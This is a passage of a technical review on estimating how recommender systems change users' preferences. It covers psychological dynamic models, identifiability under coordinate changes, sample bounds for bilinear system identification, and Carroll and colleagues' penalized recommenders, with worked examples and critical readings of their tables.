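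This calculation requires the item vectors and the step size. If $\eta$ is unknown, showing her the first item twice reveals it. Her rating would rise from 0.8 to 0.894, and only $\eta = 0.5$ produces that rise. But this treats the whole rise as a change in taste, because nothing else in the model can change. Dean and Morgenstern leave estimation from noisy ratings to future work.

### Three effects from psychology

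Biased assimilation is one guess about how exposure changes people. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) builds three others from well-known psychological effects. In each, $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the speed of change.

**Mere exposure** is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. Taste moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each item, whether or not the user liked it:

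$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \gamma\,(q_t - x_t)$$

**Operant conditioning** is the tendency to repeat what turned out well. Taste moves towards an item that was better than expected and towards its opposite if it was worse:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \gamma\,|s_t|\,\big(\mathrm{sgn}(s_t)\,q_t - x_t\big), \qquad s_t = \arctan(r_t - \bar r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the current rating and $\bar r_t$ is a discounted average of past ratings. (The printed formula for the surprise $s_t$ has the opposite sign, which contradicts the paper's own description.)

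**Hedonic adaptation** is the return of happiness to a baseline after good or bad events. Taste drifts back to a fixed $\bar x$ whatever the feed shows:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \gamma\,(\bar x - x_t)$$

Repeatedly showing a user an item they mildly dislike would help distinguish some of these models. The table gives the item's rating at each showing, with $\eta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and a baseline rating of 0.2 for hedonic adaptation.

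| Showing | Biased assimilation | Mere exposure | Hedonic adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2 | −0.29 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| 3 | −0.42 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| 4 | −0.57 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 5 | −0.72 | 0.21 | −0.06 |

Mere exposure and hedonic adaptation both raise the rating here, but under hedonic adaptation the rating would have risen just as much if the feed had shown something else.

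Operant conditioning produces cycles in Curmei and colleagues' simulations, where the recommender always picks the item with the highest predicted rating. At first, it finds an item that pleasantly surprises the user, and she likes it more each time. Once her expectations catch up, a small disappointment makes her like the item less. Lower ratings bring further disappointment, and she loses interest in everything until her expectations have fallen far enough for something else to surprise her. Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycles in the psychological literature, so the formula for operant conditioning may be wrong even if the effect is real.

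The experiments behind these models are short and mostly unlike recommender feeds. In one that Curmei and colleagues review, each additional exposure to a picture of a product raised its attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 if the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar it was. In another, listeners' happiness with a song instead fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in. Curmei and colleagues did not test their equations on data from a working recommender.

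They simulated what an optimizer could do with a mere-exposure user. Their "persistent" recommender shows only items in the direction its estimate of her taste has just moved, which leads her around the catalogue. It beat a standard softmax recommender on average rating and diversity of items, but did worse with a user whose taste was fixed. It achieved the diversity by steering the user's taste, so a high diversity score is no evidence that a recommender doesn't influence people's tastes.

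### When the item vectors are learned too

All these models take the item vectors as given. Many recommenders, including those that use matrix factorization, learn them from the same ratings. Consider the general linear model

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B q_t, \qquad r_t = q_t \cdot x_t$$

where $A$ sets how taste carries over from one step to the next and $B$ sets how items push it. Mere exposure has $A = (1-\gamma)I$ and $B = \gamma I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Hedonic adaptation has the same $A$, but $B$ is zero and there is a constant pull $\gamma\bar x$. Biased assimilation and operant conditioning don't fit this form, because the size of their push depends on the rating.

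Now pick any invertible matrix $T$. Replace every taste $x$ by $\tilde x = Tx$ and every item $q$ by $\tilde q = (T^{-1})^\top q$, the inverse transpose of $T$ times $q$. As with the relabelled coordinates of YouTube's vectors, every score stays the same:

$$\tilde q \cdot \tilde x = q^\top T^{-1} T x = q \cdot x$$

The new taste vector follows a linear rule as well:

$$\tilde x_{t+1} = (TAT^{-1})\,\tilde x_t + (TBT^\top)\,\tilde q_t$$

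The two versions therefore produce the same ratings after every sequence of items, but they can differ in which way the user moved. The table shows a mere-exposure user with $\gamma = 0.1$ who sees one politics item. Version 2 applies $T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ to version 1.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Politics item | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Sport item | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) |
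| Taste, before → after | (0, 1) → (0.1, 0.9) | (0, 1) → (0.1, 1.1) |
| Rating of politics, before → after | 0 → 0.1 | 0 → 0.1 |
| Rating of sport, before → after | 1 → 0.9 | 1 → 0.9 |

An analyst who had labelled the second coordinate "interest in sport" would conclude that this interest fell in version 1 and rose in version 2. In version 2 the user also doesn't move straight towards the item she saw, although that movement is supposed to define mere exposure.

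In both versions, seeing politics lowered her rating of the sport item by 0.1. Such effects also fade at the same rate in both, because $A$ and $TAT^{-1}$ have the same eigenvalues. But the distance her taste moved, and the angle between her taste and another user's, depend on $T$. I would therefore distrust any claim that users' tastes have converged or polarized if it rests only on distances between learned vectors. Requiring all item vectors to have length 1 helps. With enough different items, $T$ can then only rotate or reflect the vectors, which preserves distances and angles, but the individual axes still have no fixed meaning.

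Known item features remove the remaining freedom in choosing $T$. If engineers measure an item's topic, length and genre independently of the ratings, $q$ is fixed. When the items span the space, only the identity leaves them all unchanged, so $T$ must be the identity. The entries of $B$ then have definite meanings, such as how much a politics item changes a user's taste for sport.

Curmei and colleagues assume fixed item vectors, which they note is approximately true if a recommender updates its item vectors less often than its user vectors. Freezing learned vectors keeps the coordinates from shifting during an analysis, but it doesn't distinguish between the two versions in the table. Curmei and colleagues also warn that changes in users may bias learned item vectors. For instance, if a recommender always shows a video after similar ones, mere exposure to those will already have raised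 its ratings, and the video will look better than it is.

### Why the recommendations have to vary

Even with known features, the log must contain the right comparisons. Substituting the update into itself repeatedly gives

$$r_t = q_t \cdot \big(Bq_{t-1} + ABq_{t-2} + A^2Bq_{t-3} + \dots\big)$$

plus noise and whatever remains of the user's initial taste. Each rating shows how earlier items affected her response to the current one. To learn what politics does to her liking for sport, the recommender must sometimes show sport after politics.

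Suppose the recommender has settled on football, item (1, 0), and she rates it 1 every time. Mere exposure may have brought her taste to (1, 0). Or her taste may always have been (1, 0.6), with a liking for cookery, item (0, 1), that the recommender never tested. More football ratings can't distinguish these cases, but one cookery item could, because she would rate it 0 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. If instead her taste has returned to a baseline of (1, 0.6) under hedonic adaptation, no recommendation will distinguish her from someone whose taste never moves, because recommendations don't move hers either.

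The log still contains the ratings from before the recommender settled, but there may be few of them, and new ratings add no information about the untested directions. The missing condition is what engineers call persistence of excitation, which here means that the products of current and past item features must keep varying in every direction.

Huleihel, Pal and Shayevitz (2021), in *Learning User Preferences in Non-Stationary Environments*, build such variation into a recommender for users whose tastes change for reasons unrelated to the recommendations. The recommender shows everyone the same random test items and groups users who respond alike. At random times it repeats the test, and anyone who lands in a different group has probably changed. Between tests it mostly recommends what each group seems to like.

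When recommendations change tastes, a recommender that settles on the items that look best affects its users as well as the log. Lankireddy and colleagues analyse a recommender that assumes fixed tastes while its users' tastes drift towards what it shows them. The more it favours items that already look best over trying others, the more it can polarize those users. Under certain conditions, it still learns the population's preferences despite its wrong assumption. In these models, showing random items to test users' tastes also shifts those tastes.

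### How many ratings it takes

*Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations* (Sattar, Jedra and Dean, 2024) gives the first error bounds for this problem that hold with a limited amount of data. Each rating is $q_t \cdot Cx_t$ plus noise, which is called bilinear because it multiplies the item's features $q_t$ by the user's hidden state $x_t$. The unknown matrix $C$ lets the user's state have more dimensions than the items have features.

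The method ignores everything more than $L$ items back and estimates the matrices $CB, CAB, \dots, CA^{L-1}B$ by least squares. With $d$ item features, that makes $d^2L$ unknown numbers. If the items are random and the effects of old items fade, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the total error is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2L \times \text{noise}}{\delta\,(T-L)}}$$

where $T$ is the number of ratings and the noise term itself grows with $L$ and with the size of the item vectors. Four times as many ratings roughly halve the error.

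The number of unknowns is a practical obstacle. With a memory of 20 items, 10 features give 2,000 unknowns and 50 features give 50,000. An ordinary linear system with one output, which doesn't multiply the state by the current input, would have 200 and 1,000. The bounds also require more ratings than unknowns. Under the milder of their two conditions on the items, Sattar and colleagues need about $L+1$ times as many ratings as unknowns, or 42,000 in the smaller example, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They don't know whether a better proof could remove the factor of $L+1$.

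In the simulations, which used three features and five hidden dimensions, the error peaked when the number of usable ratings equalled the number of unknowns, then fell as more ratings were added. For $L = 50$, it peaked at 500 ratings. A larger $L$ gave better estimates when the system had a long memory and worse ones when it had a short memory.

All these ratings come from a single user, and few people will rate tens of thousands of randomly chosen items. A recommender could pool ratings across users, but that would require assuming that they all react in the same way, with the same $A$ and $B$.

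A further step recovers $A$, $B$ and $C$ from the estimated matrices. Even with known item features, the choice of coordinates for the hidden state is arbitrary, but $Cx$, the user's present liking for each feature, does not depend on that choice. This step requires that recommendations can move the state in every direction and that every direction eventually affects ratings. Under pure hedonic adaptation, recommendations cannot move the state because $B$ is zero. All the estimated matrices are therefore zero and contain no information about how fast the user returns to her baseline. Estimating that speed would require observing her ratings as she returns from a state away from the baseline.

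Later work extends these results. *Probabilistic Formulations for System Identification of Linear Dynamics with Bilinear Observation Models* (2025) adds terms to the rating that depend only on the state or only on the item, which could represent how generously a user rates overall and how popular an item is. *Finite Sample Identification of Partially Observed Bilinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) covers systems in which the state update multiplies the state by the input. Biased assimilation resembles these systems because an item shifts a user's preferences further the more strongly she likes or dislikes it.

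The most recent overview, by Sattar, Jedra and colleagues (2026) in *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity*, gives preference dynamics as an example of a system with bilinear observations and proves persistence of excitation for a general class of such regressions. The number of observations required grows roughly with the length of the memory times the number of regression features, and the number of features rises steeply when the update is bilinear. With three input features and a memory of five earlier items, the expansion contains 1,023 products of past inputs, compared with 45 unknowns in the 2024 model. The overview also describes a better error rate, expected under suitable noise, that replaces $1/\delta$ with $\log(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the chance of failure. Under the 2024 bound, cutting that chance from 5 percent to 0.5 percent takes ten times as many ratings for the same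 error. Under the better rate, the same cut adds only 2.3 to a problem dimension that may be in the thousands.

### Whether the recovered drift is a change of taste

Suppose a recommender has known features, varied recommendations and unlimited ratings, and recovers $A = 0.9I$ and $B = 0.1I$ exactly. These matrices match mere exposure with $\gamma = 0.1$, but a user whose taste never changes could also produce them by learning.

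The equations for mere exposure can also describe a person whose beliefs change while her tastes stay fixed. She values good work on every subject equally and wants to know what this feed does well. Each entry of $x$ is her estimate of the feed's quality on one subject. She treats each item as a sample of the feed's strengths and moves her estimates a tenth of the way towards it, as the constant-weight learner did. If her estimates for politics and sport are 0.2 and 0.6, a politics item changes them to 0.28 and 0.54. She rates each item by the enjoyment she expects from it, $q \cdot x$, which gives the same ratings as mere exposure.

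Hedonic adaptation can be a change in what a user expects. Suppose a user's enjoyment of a feed stays at 0.8, and her ratings report how far it exceeds her expectation. Her expectation starts at 0.1 and rises towards 0.4, closing a tenth of the remaining gap after each rating. Her first three ratings are 0.70, 0.67 and 0.64, and later ones approach 0.40. A taste that started at 0.70 and returned to a baseline of 0.40 at the same rate would produce the same ratings.

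The operant-conditioning model already contains an expectation, the average of past ratings, which it uses to determine surprise. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists developed the theory to explain behaviour, and that treating the result as a change in preferences is an additional assumption. Dean and Morgenstern also took their biased-assimilation equation from a 2019 model of how opinions polarize and applied it to preferences.

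A mixture of changing tastes and changing beliefs can also fit the ratings, as in the politics example. Suppose $x$ is the sum of a taste part and a belief part, each of which keeps 0.9 of its value from one step to the next. If an item $q$ adds $b_1q$ to the taste part and $b_2q$ to the belief part, the ratings determine only the sum, $b_1 + b_2 = 0.1$.

If the two parts fade at different speeds, the data can separate them. A long enough record might show that one effect shrinks by half with each step while the other shrinks by only 1 percent, but it would not show which of them is taste. Labeling the slower one as taste would be an identifying assumption, because what a user learns about which feeds to trust can last for years, and a craze can pass in a week.

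The choice of label affects what a careful recommender should do. Dean and Morgenstern's balanced mix, which holds $x$ at its starting point, protects a user from manipulation if exposure changes her tastes, but it keeps her from learning what the feed is good at if exposure would have taught her that.

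## Estimating preference shifts before deployment: Carroll and colleagues

The linear models assume a rule by which items change a user's taste. Carroll and colleagues use a neural network to learn that rule from logs, and assume only how a user with given preferences chooses from a page. They want companies to be able to predict how a recommender would change its users' preferences before deploying it, so that they can reject or retrain it if the changes look bad. By "preferences" they mean whatever drives a user's choices at the moment, which is a looser notion than taste.

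### From logged choices to predicted preferences

At step $t$ the recommender shows a slate $S_t$, the list of items on one page, and the user chooses an item $c_t$. The log holds each user's history $h_t$ of slates and choices so far. A transformer reads this history and outputs a state estimate, a probability for each preference $u$ that the user might have at the next step. The assumed choice model then turns the estimate into a probability for each item on the next slate:

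$$P(c_{t+1} \mid S_{t+1}, h_t) = \sum_{u} P(c_{t+1} \mid S_{t+1}, u)\,P(u_{t+1}=u \mid h_t)$$

Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the choices users made. The log doesn't record users' preferences, so the only feedback on a preference estimate is how well it predicts those choices.

Suppose a political feed has three types of user, and slate A offers a left-wing column (item 1) and a right-wing column (item 2). Left-wing users choose item 1 with probability 0.9, moderates with probability 0.5 and right-wing users with probability 0.1. If the network gives a user probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 of being left-wing, moderate and right-wing, the predicted probability of choosing item 1 is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.5.

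Carroll and colleagues simulate a new recommender to forecast its effect. The recommender picks a slate, and the program draws a choice at random from the predicted probabilities, then adds both to the history as if they had happened. The network uses the longer history to produce a new estimate of the user's preferences, and the cycle repeats. Averaging the estimates over many runs gives the predicted preferences at each future step.

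Drawing a definite choice each time matters because the network uses that choice to update its estimate. If the simulated user picks item 1 and preferences are stable, a well-trained network should move its estimate to 0.45, 0.5 and 0.05. Each run gradually settles on one kind of user, and a large batch of runs represents a population.

If exposure changes people, the network can learn how only from logged users with similar histories. A new recommender will create histories that no earlier one did, so the network has to generalize to them. Carroll and colleagues are hopeful that it can, because real logs usually come from many different recommenders.

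### What would have happened from the start

These forecasts begin with users as they are now. If the old recommender has already pushed everyone to an extreme, the new one may appear to change them very little. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second model that estimates how the same users would have developed if the new recommender had served them from their first visit.

Nobody can observe the same user under two recommenders, so they split the task. One network works backwards, estimating a user's initial preferences $u_0$ from her later slates and choices. Bayes' rule and the choice model then add the evidence from her first choice:

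$$P(u_0 \mid \text{all choices}) \propto P(c_0 \mid S_0, u_0)\,P(u_0 \mid \text{later slates and choices})$$

Another network takes this estimate and runs the simulation forward under the new recommender. It learns by reconstructing users' actual choices from their estimated initial preferences.

The procedure recovers only the user's initial preferences, not the rest of their starting state, and Carroll and colleagues say this makes it less accurate. For example, it would give the same forecast for two users who began with the same preferences but expected different things from the feed.

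A personalized log can also mislead the backward network. Suppose every user is a moderate and first sees slate A. The old recommender then shows a page of left-wing columns to users who made a left-wing choice and a page of right-wing columns to users who made a right-wing one, so the later page reveals the first choice. The network is trained to predict that choice, and it does this best by labeling everyone who got the left-wing page a left-wing user (predicting the choice with probability 0.9) and everyone else a right-wing user. Its estimates would then show a polarized population even though every user is a moderate. Carroll and colleagues' simulated logs avoid this problem because the recommenders that produced them ignored users' earlier choices, but most real recommenders use those choices.

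### Why they assume a choice model

Carroll and colleagues call a known choice model almost a necessity. The obvious alternative is the Baum-Welch algorithm, which jointly learns how hidden states change and how they produce observations. They reject it because, by their account, it requires linear dynamics and a hidden state with a known number of dimensions. Real users probably don't change linearly, and nobody knows how many dimensions their internal states have. They add that, as far as they know, earlier work on preference shifts assumed the users' entire dynamics, so assuming only the choice model is an improvement.

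The choice model is also necessary for a more basic reason. Without it, the network's hidden quantities could be relabeled without changing any prediction, like the coordinates of YouTube's state vector. The output can be interpreted as preferences only because the choice model fixes the probability that each preference gives to each item. This is an identifying assumption that the log can't establish.

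Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that, even under this assumption, several distributions over preferences may produce exactly the same distribution over choices, in which case the data are not enough to identify the correct one. They report that this caused no problems in their experiments.

In the political feed, if all users are moderates, half of them choose item 1 from slate A. If half are left-wing and half right-wing, the share is the same, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A company that showed only slate A could not distinguish a moderate population from a polarized one, however many users it had.

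A second slate, B, offers a heated debate (item 1) and a calm explainer (item 2). Left-wing and right-wing users choose the debate with probability 0.8, and moderates choose it with probability 0.2.

| Population | Share choosing item 1 from slate A | Share choosing item 1 from slate B |
|---|---|---|
| All moderate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Half left-wing, half right-wing | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A quarter left-wing, half moderate, a quarter right-wing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

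With both slates, every mixture of the three types produces a different pair of shares. The share for slate B gives the proportion of moderates, and the share for slate A then shows how the rest divide between left and right.

### The full-rank condition

In general, let $w$ be the list of unknown proportions of $K$ types, and let $p$ be the list of observed choice shares, one for each item on each slate. The choice model supplies a table $G$ with a row for each item on each slate and a column for each type. Each entry is the probability that this type chooses that item. Then

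$$p = Gw$$

and the shares determine every possible $w$ if and only if $G$ has rank $K$. This means that no type's column is a weighted sum of the others. With slate A alone, the moderate column (0.5, 0.5) is exactly the average of the left-wing column (0.9, 0.1) and the right-wing column (0.1, 0.9), so the rank is 2 instead of 3. Slate B raises it to 3. Without full rank, the data can still settle a few special cases. If 90 percent choose item 1 from slate A, for instance, everyone must be left-wing, because proportions can't be negative.

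Economists use the same equation to estimate how tastes vary among shoppers. In *A simple estimator for the distribution of random coefficients*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) fix a grid of possible types, compute each type's choice probabilities and estimate the proportion of people of each type by least squares. The solution is unique if the matrix of choice probabilities has full rank. Fox, Kim and colleagues also assume that the options people face are unrelated to their types. In a recommender, users with the same history must therefore get different slates for reasons unrelated to their hidden preferences.

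It is also important that the slates vary *after the same history*, because otherwise the data may not show whether users differed from the start or were changed by their choices. Suppose every new user sees slate A twice. In the polarized population, those who choose item 1 the first time choose it again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, because 90 percent of them are left-wing. The probability is also 0.82 if everyone starts as a moderate and choosing item 1 turns 90 percent of people left-wing and 10 percent right-wing, with the reverse for item 2.

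The company has to show slate B to some new users at the first step. Showing it to everyone at the second step wouldn't help, because by then both populations consist only of left-wing and right-wing users. A recommender that always gives the same page to users with the same history never varies the first slate new users see. *KuaiRand* (2022), a dataset of recommendation sequences, has the right kind of variation because it includes randomly exposed videos, but random exposure can't supply the choice model.

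Even when the full-rank condition holds in theory, it can fail in practice if the columns are nearly alike. *Nonparametric Estimation of the Random Coefficients Model* (Heiss, Hetzenecker and Osterhaus, 2019) shows that when neighbouring types have highly correlated choice probabilities, Fox and colleagues' estimator tends to pick one of them more or less at random and give the others zero weight. In applications by other economists, it gave positive weight to only 53 of 8,626 possible types of broadband customer and 194 of 83,251 types of pension customer. Adding a constraint on the squared weights spreads the estimate over neighbouring types and makes it more accurate in Heiss and colleagues' simulations. An analyst who used the original estimator on a feed might conclude that its audience had split into a few distinct groups when preferences varied smoothly.

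### The simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated users, because real logs never show a user's true preferences. Preferences and items are both directions on a circle, which they divide into 36 segments of 10 degrees. Engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, so it runs from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the opposite. A slate is a mix of the 36 kinds of content, and the user chooses kind $c$ with probability

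$$P(c \mid S, u) \propto S(c)\,e^{\beta\, c \cdot u}$$

where $S(c)$ is that kind's share of the slate. A larger $\beta$ makes choices more predictable. With $\beta = 1$, a user is 2.7 times as likely to choose a perfect match as an equally common item at right angles to her preference. With $\beta = 4$ she is 55 times as likely.

The simulation makes $\beta$ depend on the user's current preference, with one peak of 1 at 80 degrees and another of 4 at 270 degrees. A user at 270 degrees who sees an even mix of content averages about 0.86 engagement per step, while a user at 80 degrees averages about 0.45. Users start around 130 degrees, much nearer the lower peak. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would gain by shifting users' preferences.

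Users change by adopting preferences that they expect to be convenient, an idea that Carroll and colleagues adapt from an economic theory of chosen preferences. After each slate, a user forms a belief about what future slates will contain. This belief exaggerates whatever was common, because it is proportional to the cube of each item's share. A feed that is 60 percent sport and 40 percent politics leads her to expect 77 percent sport. She then gives each candidate preference $u'$ the value

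$$V(u') = \mathbb{E}\big[\,0.9\; c \cdot u_t + 0.1\; c \cdot u'\,\big]$$

and is more likely to adopt one with a higher value. The 0.9 is the weight on her present preference. (As printed, the expected item $c$ comes from her belief about the feed alone. The 0.9 term would then be the same for every candidate and have no effect, so $c$ is presumably the item she would choose if she held $u'$.)

The dataset has 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, with 7,500 for training and 2,500 for validation. In half of the trajectories, the recommender picks at random from 72 slates, each concentrated on one kind of content. In the other half, it shows an even mix 80 percent of the time and one of the 72 slates otherwise.

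### How well the estimates matched

Carroll and colleagues compared the network with an oracle, an exact Bayesian calculation that uses the true rules by which users change. On the validation trajectories, the network predicted the next preference almost as well as the oracle, and its estimates of initial preferences were also close. Its counterfactual estimates, of what would have happened under another recommender from the start, were somewhat worse. They attribute this to errors carried over from the first stage and to the change of recommender.

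They also gave the method a wrong choice model, with the wrong values of $\beta$ around the circle. The estimates stayed close to the oracle's, but got worse as the errors in $\beta$ grew. The error in predicting choices rose along with the error in the choice model. A company can measure the prediction error, so it could use whichever choice model predicts best, although this would catch only mistakes that show up in predictions.

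I would be cautious about taking these results as evidence that the identification problem is mild. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 everywhere and everyone sees an even mix of items. A population split among four preferences at right angles and a population spread evenly round the circle would choose each kind of item at rates within half a percent of each other. Telling the two apart by even two standard errors would take about 400,000 choices, and the training set has 75,000. The network can represent both populations because it describes preferences with up to four bell curves wrapped round the circle. Carroll and colleagues say this form helped the network make good estimates, but their users started in a single cluster, which is much easier to recover.

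Next they predicted how preferences would evolve under a recommender that always shows an even mix. The forecast from 1,000 simulated runs closely resembled how the preferences of 1,000 users actually evolved. Carroll and colleagues present this as generalization to a recommender that did not produce the training data, but in more than 500 of the 10,000 logged trajectories, users should have seen exactly what this recommender would have shown. In the half of the log that favoured the even mix, the chance of seeing it at all ten steps was $0.8^{10}$, or 11 percent.

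### Natural shifts and the penalized objective

Carroll and colleagues suggest judging whether a change in preferences is acceptable by comparing it with "safe shifts", changes that one has some reason to trust. The crudest safe shift is no change, which ignores that people change their minds for good reasons. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare each user with a version of her who could see and consider all the available content and had full control over how her preferences developed. No such data exist, so they substitute the changes that would happen under a random recommender and call these natural preference shifts. In the simulation, the random recommender always shows an even mix of content.

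To measure how far a recommender departs from a safe shift, they take the items that users choose under it and score them twice:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\,c_t \cdot u_t - c_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\,\big]$$

Here $u_t$ is the preference that the recommender has produced and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the one the user would have had under the safe shift. The training objective is engagement minus a penalty for each of two such measures, one for initial preferences ($u_0$) and one for natural shifts ($u_t^{\text{nat}}$). With penalty weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, the reward at each step becomes

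$$(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,c_t \cdot u_t + \nu_1\, c_t \cdot u_0 + \nu_2\, c_t \cdot u_t^{\text{nat}}$$

The penalized recommender therefore maximizes a weighted average of three measures of engagement, evaluated under the user's current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had under a random feed. Carroll and colleagues weight the three equally.

The table shows total engagement per user when the recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves and an oracle supplied the preferences.

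| Judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural-shift preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender scores higher than the myopic one by the usual measure (7.49 versus 5.71). But the items its users end up choosing have about zero value by their initial preferences (−0.08) and negative value by the preferences they would have developed under a random feed (−1.09). The myopic recommender pushes users in the same direction, but less strongly.

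The penalty reverses this but lowers engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but the fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is 30 percent and leaves the long-horizon recommender with less engagement than the plain myopic one. The penalized version was trained to maximize the sum, so its high sum is unsurprising and shows that the optimization worked. Whether 16.05 is better for users than 6.33 depends on accepting the two safe shifts as standards.

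$D$ is not a true distance, because it can be negative. For the penalized long-horizon recommender, measured against initial preferences, it is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. Users were choosing items they would have enjoyed more under their initial preferences than they did under their current ones, and this raises the objective. $D$ also doesn't measure any change that leaves the value of the chosen items the same. A user could develop a strong dislike of cookery at no penalty if the feed never showed her any.

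Two years later, Carroll, Foote and colleagues criticized both standards in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Judging by initial preferences can lock people into those preferences. If a man is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, the best policy by that standard is to keep him one. Judging by natural shifts avoids some of this but excludes helping people improve on what would have happened anyway.

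Judging outcomes by a user's natural preferences, the ones they would have without the system, can also reward harmful influence. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he tried it. Left alone, he never tries and keeps the ambition. A system that judges by his natural preferences would therefore push him into poetry and keep him there even though he hated it. Carroll and colleagues also consider requiring that preferences evolve exactly as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, the only way to meet this requirement is to do nothing.

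### Training and judging with the learned model

A company would have no oracle, so it would have to train the recommender on choices simulated by the learned model and use the same kind of model to estimate the result. The next table gives the sum of the three scores for four long-horizon recommenders, as the oracle computed it and as the learned model estimated it.

| Trained on | Penalty | Oracle's sum | Estimated sum |
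|---|---|---|---|
| The simulated users | No | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| The simulated users | Yes | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| The learned model | No | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| The learned model | Yes | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalized recommender trained on the learned model did almost as well as the one trained on the users (15.52 against 16.05), which is the most encouraging result in the paper. The estimates also rank both penalized recommenders far above both unpenalized ones. However, they reverse the order of the two penalized ones, so Carroll and colleagues are not quite right to say that the estimates preserve the ordering of the recommenders.

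The estimates are worst for the recommenders that steer most. For the unpenalized recommender trained on the learned model, the estimated sum is more than twice the true sum. Most of that error comes from the natural-shift score, which the model estimates at 1.48 when the true value is −1.83. A company using the estimate would have concluded that the feed suited the preferences people would have had anyway, when it ran against them. The estimates are probably poor because such a recommender repeats similar slates in long runs, which almost never appear in the log. The difference between the penalized and unpenalized versions was large enough to show despite this error, but the error might have hidden a smaller difference.

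### How the method would record a belief as a taste

The simulated users have beliefs about what the feed will show next, but these beliefs affect a user's choice from a given slate only by changing her preference $u_t$. Carroll and colleagues gave the method the same choice rule as the simulated users, except in the robustness test, where they gave it the wrong values of $\beta$. The experiments therefore show that the method can follow preferences that change because of beliefs. They don't test whether it can separate a taste from a belief that changes a choice directly, because no simulated user has a belief of that kind.

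In the politics example, the learner's probability of clicking rose from 0.3 to 0.8 only because she found out that the feed's articles were good. Suppose the method assumes that the probability of a click equals her preference for politics. With enough data, the network will output a preference of 0.3 before exposure and 0.8 after, a shift of 0.5, even though her preference was 0.8 throughout.

The check on choice predictions would not reveal the mistake. The predicted probabilities are exactly right at every step, so no other choice model could have a lower prediction error. Full rank doesn't help either, because it guarantees a unique answer given the choice model, and here that answer is her expected enjoyment, mislabeled as preference.

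More varied slates could sometimes expose the problem. If the feed carried a political column by a writer she already knew was good, she would click on it with probability 0.8 from the start, and a single preference for politics could not fit both that and the 0.3. But an analyst could restore the fit by adding a separate preference for the feed's own articles, and the model would then record the change in her belief as a change in that preference. To distinguish changed beliefs from changed preferences, the analyst needs either a restriction that rules out such a preference or direct measurements of what users believe.

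The mislabelling affects what a penalized recommender does. Suppose it shows this user one item at each of three steps. It scores each plan by giving equal weight to the user's current preferences, initial preferences and natural-shift preferences, which are those the user would have under a random feed that shows politics half the time.

| Plan | Current | Initial | Natural shift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
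| Politics three times | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.525 | 4.325 |
| Other news three times | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Showing only other news scores higher than showing only political articles or any mixture of the two. But by her actual taste, three political articles are worth 2.4 to her and three other stories are worth 1.5. Like Dean and Morgenstern's balanced mix, the penalty keeps a user who is learning from finding out what the feed does well. The scores would be the same if exposure had changed her taste rather than her beliefs.

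The 2024 paper uses one hidden variable, a "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how a person evaluates an outcome. It does not try to separate changed tastes from changed beliefs. Carroll and colleagues observe that changing an example's story but not its mathematics can make the same influence seem desirable instead of objectionable, so the formal structure may not determine which policy is best. In the politics example, whether she learned something or her preferences changed is such a difference in the story.

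One way to avoid assuming a choice model is to measure changes in behaviour directly. Carroll and colleagues (2022) mention this option but say it would lose the underlying structure of preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes something similar, a budget for how far a system may move a person's preferences from where a baseline policy would have taken them, with a limit on each step as well as on the total. When the preferences can't be observed, it would compare the probabilities of the person's actions in a fixed situation. Such a budget needs no choice model. But if the baseline feed never showed this user any politics, her shift would use up 0.5 of the budget whether the new feed had informed her or changed her taste.

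### Stated limits, and real data since 2022

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their test is idealized. They can't guarantee that the results would carry over to real people, whose preferences probably also depend on beliefs about the world, not just about the feed. The method assumes no particular structure for these beliefs, but it might need far more data, and more varied data, to capture their effects. A realistic choice model would also be hard to design. Users in their test must always choose something from the slate, though adding an option to choose nothing would fix that. They also concede that a preference, as they define it, explains behaviour at one moment but doesn't capture what people want in the long term.

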